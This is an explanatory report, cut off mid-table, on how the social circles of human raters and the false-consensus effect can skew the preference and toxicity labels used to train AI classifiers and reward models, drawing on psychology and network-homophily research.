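# Raters' Social Circles and Misjudged Consensus in Preference Data

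## What raters are asked, and what their labels are taken to show

Preference data are records of human judgement that developers use to teach AI systems what counts as acceptable, toxic or helpful. Raters, also called annotators, read a comment or a pair of chatbot answers and pick an option on a form. Some work for contractors of large technology firms, and others do piecework on crowdsourcing sites. Their choices become labels, and a model trained on those labels makes the same sort of judgement about text that no rater has seen.

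Developers usually treat a rater's label as evidence of what a larger group thinks. A developer who trains a filter on ten people's reactions, for example, wants it to suit the readers of a whole site. Some developers explicitly ask raters to judge what other people would find offensive or useful. Raters then have to rely on their impressions of other people, which come largely from the people they know.

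The rater pool is the people who supply a dataset's labels, and the target population is the people whose views those labels should represent. A rater's social circle is the people the rater is regularly in contact with. Homophily is the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves, so that friends and colleagues are more alike in age, schooling or politics than random strangers are.

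### From ratings to a trained model

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories or scores how likely an item is to belong to one. It is trained on items that people have already labeled. The model scores each item, and an algorithm compares the score with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap. This process repeats over the whole dataset. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, describes a system that scores a comment by its similarity to comments people had called toxic. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page, but its influence will last longer because researchers have used its scores to label datasets, filter the text that language models train on and grade the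 models afterwards.

Much of the public evidence about Jigsaw's labels comes from Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released 1.8 million of these comments with crowd ratings of "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Up to ten raters saw a typical comment. According to notebook.community's *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a copy of the data page for a later competition, a comment's label is the fraction of its ratings that were "Very Toxic" or "Toxic", and the competition's scoring treated a comment as toxic if that fraction was 0.5 or more. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives an example in which seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, and a system might then predict a 70% likelihood that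 someone will find it toxic.

Averaging of this kind preserves how divided the raters were, whereas a majority vote gives the same label to a comment that six raters in ten call toxic and one that all ten call toxic. Analysts often convert the averages into majority labels themselves. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for instance, does this for 448,000 of the same comments. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) call majority voting standard practice and trace it to the assumption that each comment has one correct label, which the vote will uncover. They doubt that a comment must have one correct label for toxicity.

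In the other common format, raters compare items. *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, a later Jigsaw competition, concedes that majority votes lose meaningful information and that each person may have their own bar for toxicity. It argues that choosing the more toxic of two comments is much easier because raters don't have to decide where the bar sits, although people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic.

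Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They use many such picks to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the usual formulation, if answers X and Y have scores r(X) and r(Y), the predicted chance that a rater prefers X is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))). Equal scores give 50%. If 54% of raters prefer X, the scores that fit best differ by ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. Most developers also penalise drift from the starting model, which limits the effect of this training, but the chatbot can still end up giving the kind of answer a slim majority of raters preferred almost every time.

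Search engines use both formats. According to figures collected in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), Google has about 16,000 contract raters and in 2023 ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments, in which raters compared results with and without a proposed change. Google also combines individual ratings into an "information satisfaction" score from 0 to 100. It uses ratings to evaluate its ranking systems and as some of the data it trains them on.

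All of this arithmetic works equally well whatever question the rater had in mind.

### Three questions behind one label

Suppose someone comments on a local news story about schools, "Parents who homeschool are just too lazy to get up in the morning." A developer could ask a rater about this comment in at least three ways.

An own-view question is about the rater's own reaction, such as "Do you find this offensive?" A consensus question is about what other people think, such as "Would most people find this offensive?" A rule question is about whether a text breaks a rule, such as "Does this comment break the site's policy?" A rater who homeschools her children might correctly answer yes to the own-view question and no to the consensus question about a remark on homeschooling, because she has noticed that few other people mind such remarks.

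Whether the homeschooling comment breaks a rule depends on which rule is applied. The rating form in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) covers profanity, insults and attacks on identity separately. The comment is not profane, because it contains no swear words. It is an insult under the form's definition, because it is negative about a group of people. Whether it attacks an identity is arguable, because the form's list of grounds, which is explicitly incomplete, includes race, religion and disability but not homeschooling.

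So two raters who disagree about this comment may have answered different questions, and the merged label will not show this. The questions also differ in how an answer can be wrong. A rater who answers carefully and sincerely can hardly be mistaken about being offended. A rater's reading of a rule can be checked against its text or with whoever wrote it. The consensus question is a factual question about a number, so a good survey of the target population could show that a rater's answer is false.

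A misjudged consensus is a wrong estimate of how many people hold a view, whatever the cause. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied one pattern in such estimates, called false consensus, in which people who hold a view estimate it to be more common than people who do not hold it do. Some datasets are openly exposed to the problem because they ask raters for these estimates. For example, Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms, includes raters' estimates of how many people would agree with each norm.

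Zhang and colleagues describe a related gap in toxicity work: developers intend to model the probability that an average reader would find a comment toxic, but they actually model the probability that a rater with limited time and attention would. The survey then separates disagreement that shrinks when raters get more information from disagreement that persists. Differences in raters' own reactions mostly persist. Misjudgments of consensus should shrink, since a rater who learns the true level of agreement has no reason to keep a wrong estimate, but developers rarely have that information to give.

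### The wording of real instructions

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity has circulated in several versions that differ by a word. Perspective API's public page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The Civil Comments raters saw "likely to make you leave a discussion", and slides from Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, also use "you". Goyal and colleagues, who had 25,500 of the comments relabelled, use "people" in the body of their paper and "a user" in the rating form in their appendix.

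Read literally, these four wordings are different questions. With "you", the question is about the rater's own view. With "people", it is closer to a question about consensus, but it doesn't specify how many people have to leave. "A user" could mean a typical reader or an unusually sensitive one. "Someone" is the loosest wording, because on a large enough site almost any comment will drive somebody away. A rater working quickly may well read all four the same way, but the label does not show which reading the rater chose.

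Recruitment can also test how well raters apply a rule. For the relabelling, Goyal and colleagues gave their vendor 50 screening questions with explanations. Candidates had to maintain at least 75% accuracy, and the vendor picked the highest scorers. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the identity groups under study out of the screening to avoid asserting correct answers there. Such screening is a sensible guard against careless work. But a question about a person's own reaction has no answer key, and this screening excluded people whose judgements differed from the key too often.

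Jigsaw describes Perspective's output as the likelihood that "someone will perceive the text as toxic". If seven of ten raters label a text toxic, we can infer a likelihood of 70% only if the raters resemble the person reading it.

Google's instructions for search raters mix the questions more openly. Section 0.2 of the current edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is headed "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale", the locale being the language and place a rater works on. Google tells raters to base their ratings on the written instructions and examples unless a task indicates otherwise, which makes rating a question of applying rules. It also tells them to "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale", which requires a view of what other people there think. Raters are to leave out their own opinions, preferences, religious beliefs and political views. Two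 pages later, Google lists "Your experience using the web as an ordinary user" first among the things a successful page-quality rater needs. Raters must therefore set aside their own opinions but use their own experience to judge what other people think.

The wording of section 0.2 has been stable for some time and is the same in Google's *General Guidelines* (2024). An older version had the heading "Raters Must Represent the User". Google later changed the heading and added the sentence excluding personal opinions, which Search Engine Land reported at the time in *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds*.

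Google has good reason to exclude raters' personal opinions, since a search engine for a whole country should not follow the politics of whoever rated the page. But a rater who sets a personal opinion aside must judge by something else, and section 0.2 gives no figures on what people in the locale believe. Google does warn raters that users come from many backgrounds and may have needs unlike their own. It also asks anyone who lacks knowledge of the locale to tell their employer, which will identify a rater who has just moved there but not a longtime resident whose acquaintances all agree with each other.

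### One population, two groups

A constructed case helps to keep the possible errors apart. Let 60% of the target population belong to group A and 40% to group B. A comment appears, and 30% of A and 70% of B object to it. The share of the whole population that objects is

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 18% + 28% = 46%.

The right answer to "Would most people object?" is therefore no, by a small margin, even though most of group B does object.

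The numbers are invented, and the gap between the groups is deliberately large. Real gaps vary a good deal. Goyal and colleagues compared African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of Americans who identified as neither. For about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating of each of the first two pools differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. With only five ratings per pool, chance would produce some gaps of that size. The differences ran in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the control pool's overall odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. By contrast, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a broader survey of 17,280 people by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, found that people from groups historically at risk of harassment, and people who had experienced it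 themselves, were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

A developer can find the 46% in two ways. One is to ask many people the own-view question and count the objections. With few raters, the result can be wrong by chance. If ten raters are drawn at random from the population and a comment is labeled toxic when at least half of them object, this comment has about a 52% chance of getting the toxic label. With a thousand raters, the chance is below 1%. Hiring more raters doesn't correct for a pool whose proportions differ from the population's. If 80% of the raters come from group A, the expected share of objections is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%, however many raters there are. The developer can correct this by weighting the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. This is called post-stratification, and in this example it brings the expected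 share back to exactly 46%.

The other way is to put the consensus question to each rater. Each rater then has to estimate the 46% alone, based on the reactions that rater has seen. A member of A who knew only members of A, and assumed they represented the public, would estimate that 30% of people object. A member of B who knew only members of B, and made the same assumption, would estimate 70% and answer that most people object. Real social circles are more mixed, but homophily makes them less mixed than the public. Weighting the groups correctly does not correct either rater's estimate. If most of the pool comes from similar circles, the raters can agree closely and still be wrong, which looks like quality on the usual measures of rater agreement.

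No known study has measured both whom raters mix with and how they label. There is therefore no direct evidence on when a rater's surroundings distort a label, or on whether better recruitment, weighting or different questions can correct the distortion. The link has to be inferred from psychology and network research on how people estimate what others think, and from separate machine-learning research on how raters differ.

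## False consensus and the errors it is confused with

Psychologists measure false consensus by comparing the estimates of people who hold a view with the estimates of people who don't. Suppose a researcher asks everyone what share of the population objects to the comment from the two-group example, where the true figure is 46%. Objectors estimate 55% on average, and everyone else estimates 40%. That 15-point difference is false consensus. The definition does not depend on the true figure or on which view is in the majority. If objectors had estimated 30% and everyone else 10%, both groups would have been too low, but the objectors would still have shown false consensus.

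Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, named the effect and stressed that the claim is relative. Someone who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few others would do it, but probably finds it less odd than the rest of us do. Choi and Cha (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, use this meaning when they describe the standard test. Other summaries are looser, such as *False Consensus Effect* by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, which defines it as overestimating how far other people share one's beliefs. That is a different claim, and the best-known experiment on the subject shows that it is sometimes false.

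### The sandwich-board study

Ross and colleagues ran four studies with Stanford undergraduates. In the first, 320 students each read one of four stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to sign a release letting a supermarket use their filmed remark in a commercial. They estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option and then gave their own choice. Students who would sign the release thought 76% of their peers would sign, and students who would refuse thought 57% would. Of the students who read that story, 66% said they would sign. Across the four stories, the gap between the two groups' estimates averaged 17 points.

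A second study covered 34 traits, habits and expectations. The difference was in the predicted direction for 32 of them, though many of the differences were small. The researchers found no reliable effect for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

People may not do what they say they would do, so the last study used a real request. An experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board and count people's remarks. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half the students and "Repent" for the other half. Students would get their course credit whether or not they agreed. Each student privately ticked yes or no, then estimated how many others would agree.

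| Sign | Students who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Repent | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62% | 33% |

The students who agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" sign underestimated by nine points how many others would agree. They still showed false consensus, because the students who refused gave an even lower estimate. With the two signs combined, the students who agreed were almost exactly right, and nearly all the error came from those who refused. The 29-point gap between the groups would look the same if nearly all the error had come from those who agreed.

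In 1985, Mullen and colleagues pooled experiments on false consensus in a meta-analysis. Zubrod and colleagues report that it covered 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect. The average correlation was 0.31, so a person's own answer accounted for about a tenth of the variation in estimates. The effect was weaker when people judged many items, when they gave their own answer before estimating, and when the group they estimated for was broad. Raters usually judge many items and often have a broad public in mind, so the gaps found with short questionnaires about fellow students may be larger than those in labeling.

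The effect has also held up in a much larger test. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a project that reran published psychology experiments on large samples, repeated two of the Stanford stories. Among 7,205 people, those who would sign the supermarket's release estimated that 69% of others would sign, while those who would refuse estimated 43%. Among 7,827 people, those who would pay a traffic fine estimated that 72% of others would pay, while those who would contest it estimated 49%. Both gaps are wider than the ones from 1977. Some other effects tested in the project nearly disappeared, including the influence of a number in a phone's name on forecasts of its sales.

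### Why a gap does not prove bad reasoning

When two groups give different estimates of the same percentage, at least one of them is wrong. Both groups may still have reasoned well, because they had different evidence. Each person's own answer is evidence about what the public thinks, and that answer differs between the groups.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this argument in 1989 and calculated how large the difference should be. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain his calculation with an urn. The urn holds 100 chips, each red or blue, and every possible mix is equally likely. Before a chip is drawn, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is 50%. Drawing one blue chip rules out an all-red urn and makes mostly blue urns more likely than mostly red ones, because they are more likely to produce a blue chip. The probability that the urn is 80%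 blue, for example, rises from 0.0099 to 0.0158. Averaging all the mixes, weighted by their new probabilities, gives an estimate of 67% blue.

For a large population there is a shortcut. After n draws, of which k were blue, the estimate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Someone who draws one blue chip should estimate that 2/3 of the chips are blue, and someone who draws one red chip should estimate 1/3. The same reasoning applies when the chip is a person's own reaction to a comment. Someone who starts with no idea how the public feels and knows only that they themselves object should estimate that two thirds of people object, while someone who knows only that they don't object should estimate one third. Their estimates differ by 33 points, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. By this standard, the Stanford students' gaps of 17 and 29 points were, if anything, too small.

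This would make a consensus question nearly useless. If raters had only their own views to go on, every objector would answer yes to "Would most people object?" and everyone else would answer no, so the answers would just repeat those views. Asking for percentages would not help much. In the two-group example, the estimates would average 49%, close to the true 46%, but only because the true figure is near 50%. For a comment that 10% of people object to, the same rational raters' estimates would average 37%.

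*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) builds on Dawes's point. It assumes that each person has some private evidence, which shapes both their own answer and their prediction of others' answers. The two are therefore related, although the answer does not directly affect the prediction.

The defence weakens as people learn more about others. By the same formula, changing one answer among n moves the estimate by 1/(n + 2). The shift is 33 percentage points if a person knows only their own answer, 8 if they know ten answers including their own, and 1 if they know a hundred. The Stanford students had met plenty of other students, but few can have seen anyone decide whether to wear a sign reading "Repent", so it is hard to say how much relevant evidence they had.

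### A test for "truly false" consensus

Krueger and Clement designed a measure to identify people who rely on their own answers more than the facts justify. For each item, they subtract the actual percentage of people who agree with it from the person's estimate. They then correlate these errors with the person's own answers across many items. A positive correlation means that the person overestimates how common the views they share are, relative to the views they don't.

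Their example uses four film actors. Suppose 70% of the public likes A, 70% likes B, 30% likes C and 30% likes D, and one filmgoer likes everyone but D. If he estimates 80% for each actor he likes and 20% for D, his errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10. These correlate at 0.66 with his own tastes, so he has projected too much. If he estimates 60% for each actor he likes and 40% for D, the errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation is −0.17. In both cases he makes the sensible guess that the actors he likes are more popular than D, but he puts the gap at 60 points in the first case and 20 in the second.

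The researchers gave 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry". The students said whether they agreed with each statement and later estimated what percentage of adults would agree. The researchers compared these estimates with national figures for the inventory. For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave higher average estimates than students who disagreed. The average correlation on the new measure was 0.16, small but clearly above zero. When the published correlations are roughly converted into percentage points, the statements a student agreed with were about 6 points more popular nationally than the ones the student rejected, but the student estimated the gap at about 14 points.

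Some students read a warning about the bias just before making their estimates, some saw the actual percentage after each estimate, and some got both. Neither the warning, the feedback, nor the combination reduced the bias. Feedback did cut the average error from about 22 points to about 19, because students learned to make less extreme guesses. It could hardly have cut the error further, since the correct percentage for one statement gave no information about the next.

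Projection also made the students' estimates slightly more accurate. The estimates correlated only weakly with the national figures (0.07), and the correlation disappeared once Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. But students with unusual views projected about as much as students with typical ones, so their estimates were the least accurate. If raters behave the same way, those whose reactions are most valuable for showing a range of views will be among the least reliable judges of what most people think.

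A positive score on this test shows that people projected more than the facts justified, but not why they did. A student who estimated national opinion by accurately counting her friends' opinions would also get a positive score if her friends resembled her more than the country does.

### Errors with similar names

At least three other errors can look like false consensus. The cases below all use the comment from the two-group example, to which 46% of the population objects. The estimates are invented.

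| Error | Objectors estimate that... object | Everyone else estimates that... object |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | 55% | 40% |
| False uniqueness | 40% | 55% |
| Plain inaccuracy | 20% | 20% |
| Pluralistic ignorance | 65% | 65% |
| False consensus with pluralistic ignorance | 75% | 60% |

False uniqueness, the reverse of false consensus, occurs when people who hold a view, or have a particular experience or habit, estimate it to be rarer than other people do. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, found that on one version of their questionnaire, people who had lacked money for food at some point in the past year estimated this to be less common than other people did.

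Plain inaccuracy is a wrong estimate with no particular relation to the person's own view. For example, *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found that people in China overestimated by 17 points the share of their compatriots who think climate change is mainly human-caused. Such an average does not show whether people who held the view gave higher estimates than people who did not.

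Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately hold a view they believe is rare. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* gives an example. At that rate, a policy with 70% support would seem to have not much more than 35%, and many of its supporters would think they were in the minority.

The errors can also occur together. Geiger and colleagues describe an Australian survey in which people thought only a minority believed in human-caused climate change, when about half or more did. They also vastly overestimated the number of people who thought the climate was not changing at all, and those who doubted climate change overestimated it the most.

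The difference matters for labels because false consensus divides a mixed rater pool. In the first row of the table, objectors answer yes to "Would most people object?" and everyone else answers no, so the developer can see that raters disagree. With pluralistic ignorance, all raters wrongly answer yes. Measured agreement would be very high, and post-stratification would not change the result, because every group gives the same wrong answer.

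### How a form can reverse the effect

Galesic and colleagues suspected that false consensus depends partly on how researchers ask about it. They recruited 104 people through Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and asked them about ten characteristics, such as smoking every day or believing in God. Participants then estimated how common each characteristic was in their social circle and in the United States. The form randomly asked for the percentage of people with the characteristic, the percentage without it, or both, which had to add up to 100.

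Comparing answers from different forms changed the size of the false consensus effect and sometimes its direction. The effect shrank when people without a characteristic estimated the share of people like themselves. When people with and without the characteristic each estimated only their own group's share, some characteristics showed false uniqueness instead.

The proposed explanation is imperfect recall. People search their memory for acquaintances in the category the form names but miss some, so they underestimate its size. For example, a rater's circle might match the public exactly, with 46% who would object to the comment and 54% who would not, and the rater might recall 80% of the relevant people, the rate in one of the researchers' simulations.

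- Asked what percentage would object, the rater answers 0.8 × 46 = 37%.
- Asked what percentage would not object, the rater answers 0.8 × 54 = 43%, which implies that 57% would.
- Asked for both, the rater misses people on each side equally, and the estimate stays at 46%.

So the wording alone can move an estimate from one side of 50% to the other. If objectors got the first form and everyone else got the second, there would be a 20-point false uniqueness effect even if everyone had identical social circles.

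The experiment was small, and only about 19 of the participants had lacked money for food, or roughly six for each form, so that particular reversal could easily be chance. The general idea has more support. *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2018) later built it into a fuller model of how people sample their acquaintances, and again found that which effect appears depends on homophily and on how the question is asked.

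Participants in these experiments did not label comments, so advice for label forms is an inference. Asking how many people would find a comment toxic is probably not interchangeable with asking how many would find it acceptable. A developer who switches between these questions partway through a project may shift the labels even if the raters don't change. Asking for both percentages is safer. A yes-or-no question such as "Would most people find this offensive?" also mentions only one side, and if recall works the same way there, it will make raters more likely to answer no.

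Vague wording is a separate hazard. Gilovich (1990), in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, found larger effects for questions that leave more room for interpretation. People settle on one meaning of a vague term such as "toxic", answer for themselves, and then assume that others had the same meaning in mind.

### What causes false consensus

Most explanations assume that people's own views shape their estimates of others' views. Those estimates could also shape the views people report, so a rater who believes that everyone finds a word offensive may start to report being offended. Krueger and Clement tested this in an experiment based on the sandwich-board study. Of the people who first heard that 20 students had all agreed to wear the board, 43% said they would too, compared with 31% of those who answered before hearing it. The difference fell just short of the usual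 standard for statistical significance, so conformity remains possible. It would affect answers to questions about raters' own views as well as questions about consensus.

The oldest explanation is that people like to think their choices are normal, which motivates them to believe that others would choose the same way. If that were the main cause, the effect should be stronger once people have committed themselves to an answer, but the 1985 meta-analysis found no sign of this. Whether the choice was real also made little difference. The gap was 29 points for the students who faced the sandwich board and 31 points for another 104 who only imagined it.

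The best evidence for motivation comes from politics. During the 2023 dispute over Israel's courts, supporters of the government's reform estimated that 51% of people supported it, and opponents estimated that 54% opposed it. *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform* reports that people with more extreme views showed a larger false consensus effect. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but people with extreme views may also have more one-sided social circles.

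Dawes's explanation, rational inference, predicts that people will give a randomly chosen stranger's answer as much weight as their own, because the two are equally informative. In another of Krueger and Clement's experiments, 97 students estimated how many people would agree with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", saw the answer of someone supposedly picked at random, and estimated again. The students' own answers made a difference of 21 points to their final estimates, while the stranger's answer made a difference of less than 10.

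In the sandwich-board version, 222 participants estimated how many Stanford students had agreed to wear the board, then imagined hearing that one, then three, then 20 randomly met students had all agreed. By the urn formula, 20 out of 20 should bring anyone's estimate to about 95%. People who would have worn the board themselves estimated 67%, and people who would have refused estimated 52%. At that stage, a person's own answer should have changed the estimate by less than 5 points, but the two groups were still 15 points apart. Some participants may not have taken the 20 imaginary students seriously.

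Another 97 people answered the urn problem itself. After one blue chip, three quarters of them still estimated 50%. People who see no information in a single chip are unlikely to be treating their own response as a sample of one, even if their estimates of consensus sometimes match Dawes's figures.

Ease of recall is harder to test. A person's own choice and the reasons for it come to mind readily, while the alternative takes more effort to imagine. Krueger and Clement doubt that this fully explains false consensus, because their students could easily work out what someone with the opposite view would estimate and still didn't adjust their own estimates much. But the experiment on question forms suggests that recall does matter, because estimates shifted with the category people had to recall.

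That leaves biased sampling, in which people generalise from acquaintances who resemble them. Galesic and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between differences in the social circles their participants described and differences in their estimates for the whole country. Biased sampling can't easily explain the original sandwich-board result, because the students had presumably never seen their friends face that choice. It is a more plausible explanation for how people judge others' reactions to jokes, insults and politics, which they witness all the time. But the correlation relies on participants' descriptions of their own circles, and someone who wrongly assumes that the public agrees with them may wrongly assume the same about their friends. Researchers would have to ask the friends to rule that out.

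## How a social circle becomes a mistaken picture of the public

If people judge the public by the people they know, the size of their error depends on how much their social circles differ from the public, a difference measured by homophily. The evidence that people judge the public this way is weaker than the evidence that their circles are one-sided.

### Measuring homophily

The simplest measure of how much people favour their own group is the share of their contacts who are in it, but this misleads when groups differ in size. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010) imagine a group that makes up 95% of a population and has 96% of its friendships within the group. Its members barely favour each other, because random mixing would give 95%. A group that makes up only 5% of a population and has the same share of internal friendships is almost closed to outsiders.

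The Coleman index, named after the sociologist James Coleman, corrects for group size. If H is the share of a group's contacts who belong to the same group, and w is the group's share of the population, the index is

(H − w) / (1 − w).

The numerator is the excess over random mixing, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. A group that mixes at random scores 0, a group with no outside contacts scores 1, and a group that favours outsiders scores below 0. In the example above, the large group scores 0.2 and the small one 0.96.

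Currarini and colleagues calculated the index for each racial group in 84 American middle and high schools, using surveys that began in 1994. Students named up to five friends of each sex from a list of everyone at their school. Mid-sized groups kept to themselves the most. On the fitted curve, a group that makes up 5% of its school scores about 0.13, a group just under half scores 0.52, and a group of 90% scores 0.06. Small groups kept to themselves more in schools with over 1,000 students, perhaps because even a small share of a large school is enough people to fill a club.

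Preference is only part of the reason students' friends tend to share their race. *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2009), a related analysis of the same data, estimated that students preferred friends of their own race and also met same-race students more often than the school's make-up would suggest. So a student with no racial preference could still end up with disproportionately many friends of their own race.

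Besides race and ethnicity, Galesic and colleagues list age, religion and socioeconomic status as traits with high homophily. They add that people tend to adopt the beliefs and habits of those around them, so friends can come to share opinions that had nothing to do with how they became friends.

### What each group sees in the two-group example

Suppose that 80% of the contacts of people in group A are also in A, and 70% of the contacts of people in group B are also in B. Both groups then have a Coleman index of 0.5, because (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.4 and (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6 both equal 0.5. Suppose also that people choose their contacts within each group without regard to whether they object to the comment. On average, the share of contacts who object is then

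- for raters in A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%
- for raters in B: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 58%

If raters assumed the public was like their own circles, those in A would estimate 38%, which is 8 points too low, and those in B would estimate 58%, which is 12 points too high. Asked "Would most people object?", raters in A would correctly answer no, while raters in B would wrongly answer yes. The average estimate over the whole population would still be exactly right, at 0.6 × 38% + 0.4 × 58% = 46%.

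The errors cancel because contacts are mutual and, in this example, everyone has the same number of them. Suppose there are 100 people with ten contacts each. The 60 people in A have 600 contacts in total, of which 120 are with B. The 40 people in B have 400, of which 120 are with A, so the two counts match. Each person appears in ten other people's circles, so the 46 objectors account for 460 of the 1,000 contacts. Homophily affects whose circles the objectors appear in, but their average share of a circle is still 46%.

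This only helps a developer who collects percentages from both groups in the right proportions. If every rater comes from A, the average stays at 38%. Individual raters' percentages will also vary a lot, because ten contacts are a small sample. A rater in A has about a 12% chance of finding that six or more of her ten contacts object.

False consensus appears here too, although nobody projects their own view onto others. Most objectors are in group B (28 of the 46) and most other people are in group A (42 of the 54), so objectors see 50% of their contacts objecting on average, while everyone else sees 42%. This 8-point gap is modest for such divided circles. The Coleman index is only 0.08 when measured by opinion instead of group, because both groups are split over the comment. Social circles that are strongly sorted by race or age can be only weakly sorted by reactions to a particular remark.

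### A network model and a three-country survey

Lee and Karimi, working with four colleagues, asked how much misjudgment the shape of a network could produce without any help from faulty reasoning. Their article, *Homophily and Minority-Group Size Explain Perception Biases in Social Networks* (2019), measures error as a ratio:

perceived share of the minority / true share of the minority.

A ratio of 1 means the person's estimate is accurate, and a higher ratio means they overestimate the minority's share. In the two-group example the objectors are a 46% minority, so a typical rater in A has a ratio of 38/46 = 0.83 and one in B has 58/46 = 1.26. The same error changes the ratio more when the minority is small. Overestimating by 5 points gives a ratio of 2 if the true share is 5%, but only 1.11 if it is 46%.

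The model builds a network by adding one person at a time, and each newcomer links to two people already there. Newcomers are more likely to link to people who already have many links. A homophily setting, h, determines how strongly they favour their own group. The chance of linking to someone is proportional to h if that person is in the same group and to 1 − h otherwise. Group membership makes no difference when h is 0.5, and the groups form separate communities when h is 1. This scale differs from the Coleman index, so the index of 0.5 in the two-group example corresponds to an h of roughly 0.75.

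Everyone in the model assumes that the minority's share of the whole network equals its share among their own contacts. When h is above 0.5, members of the minority overestimate its size and members of the majority underestimate it, which is false consensus. When h is below 0.5, both errors reverse, which is false uniqueness. Both errors grow as the minority shrinks. Members of a 10% minority who know only each other would conclude that everyone is like them, an estimate ten times the minority's actual size.

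The researchers also measured h in six real networks, five of them by gender. It was 0 between Brazilian sex workers and their clients, 0.17 on a Swedish dating site, 0.47 on Facebook at an American university, 0.53 among programmers on GitHub and 0.55 among co-authors in computer science. In the sixth network, of citations between two branches of physics, it was 0.92. Homophily can also differ between groups in the same network. On GitHub it was 0.69 for women and 0.54 for men, and the model accurately predicted what women would see only when it used both figures. The researchers calculated what people in such networks would observe but did not ask them what they believed.

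The researchers surveyed 101 people in the United States, 99 in Germany and 100 in South Korea. Participants answered questions about themselves, such as whether they smoked or had recently given to charity, then estimated how common each answer was among the people they knew and in their country. Where a participant's reported circle showed high homophily, people in the minority mostly overestimated the minority's size, and people in the majority underestimated it. Where homophily was low, false consensus was much weaker or reversed. The pattern was similar in all three countries.

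Participants sometimes overestimated the size of minorities below 20% of the population even when the model predicted they would underestimate it, for instance when they belonged to the majority and had social circles much like themselves. The researchers suggest that random error causes this. If 3% of someone's contacts smoke, a careless estimate can be 10 points too high but at most 3 points too low, so the errors do not cancel out. If the same happens with comments that few people object to, raters will tend to overestimate how many people object, whatever their circles look like.

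Two weaknesses limit what the survey can show. Like the experiment on question forms, it relied on participants' own descriptions of their circles. The true shares are also less certain than they look. An earlier draft of the article, *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (Lee, Karimi and colleagues, 2017), put recent attendance at worship in Germany at 33%, while the published version puts it at 10%. A guess of 30% would be nearly right by the first figure but three times the second.

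Lee and Karimi simulated people comparing impressions with friends by averaging each person's estimate with those of their contacts. This improved accuracy in networks where people mostly knew others unlike themselves, but made no notable difference where homophily was high. In the two-group example, a rater in A who sees 38% would hear an average of 42% from her contacts. Averaging the two gives 40%, which is still 6 points too low.

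### From the circle to an estimate, step by step

In the network model, people report exactly what they see. The social sampling model, which Galesic and colleagues published in 2018, adds two mental processes and treats an estimate as the result of a three-step search of memory for people.

1. The person calls to mind the people they know.
2. They set aside those who seem least like the population in question. For a broad public, this means the people most like themselves. The similarity parameter is the proportion they keep.
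3. They recall which of the remaining people have the characteristic, but miss some. The recall parameter is the chance of remembering each one.

The researchers illustrate this with a country in which everyone votes for either a red or a blue party and 60% vote red. If a red voter's circle has a Coleman index of 0.3, 72% of the people in it vote red. With a similarity parameter of 0.9, she sets aside the tenth of her circle most like herself, all of them red. In a circle of 100, that leaves 62 red voters among 90 people, or 69%. With a recall parameter of 0.9, she remembers nine tenths of those red voters and answers 62%. Her answer is close to the true 60% only because homophily raised it by 12 points and the two later steps lowered it by 10.

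A blue voter goes through the same steps but sets aside blue voters. The table compares the two for circles with strong and weak homophily.

| Percentage voting red | Red voter, strong homophily | Blue voter, strong homophily | Red voter, weak homophily | Blue voter, weak homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
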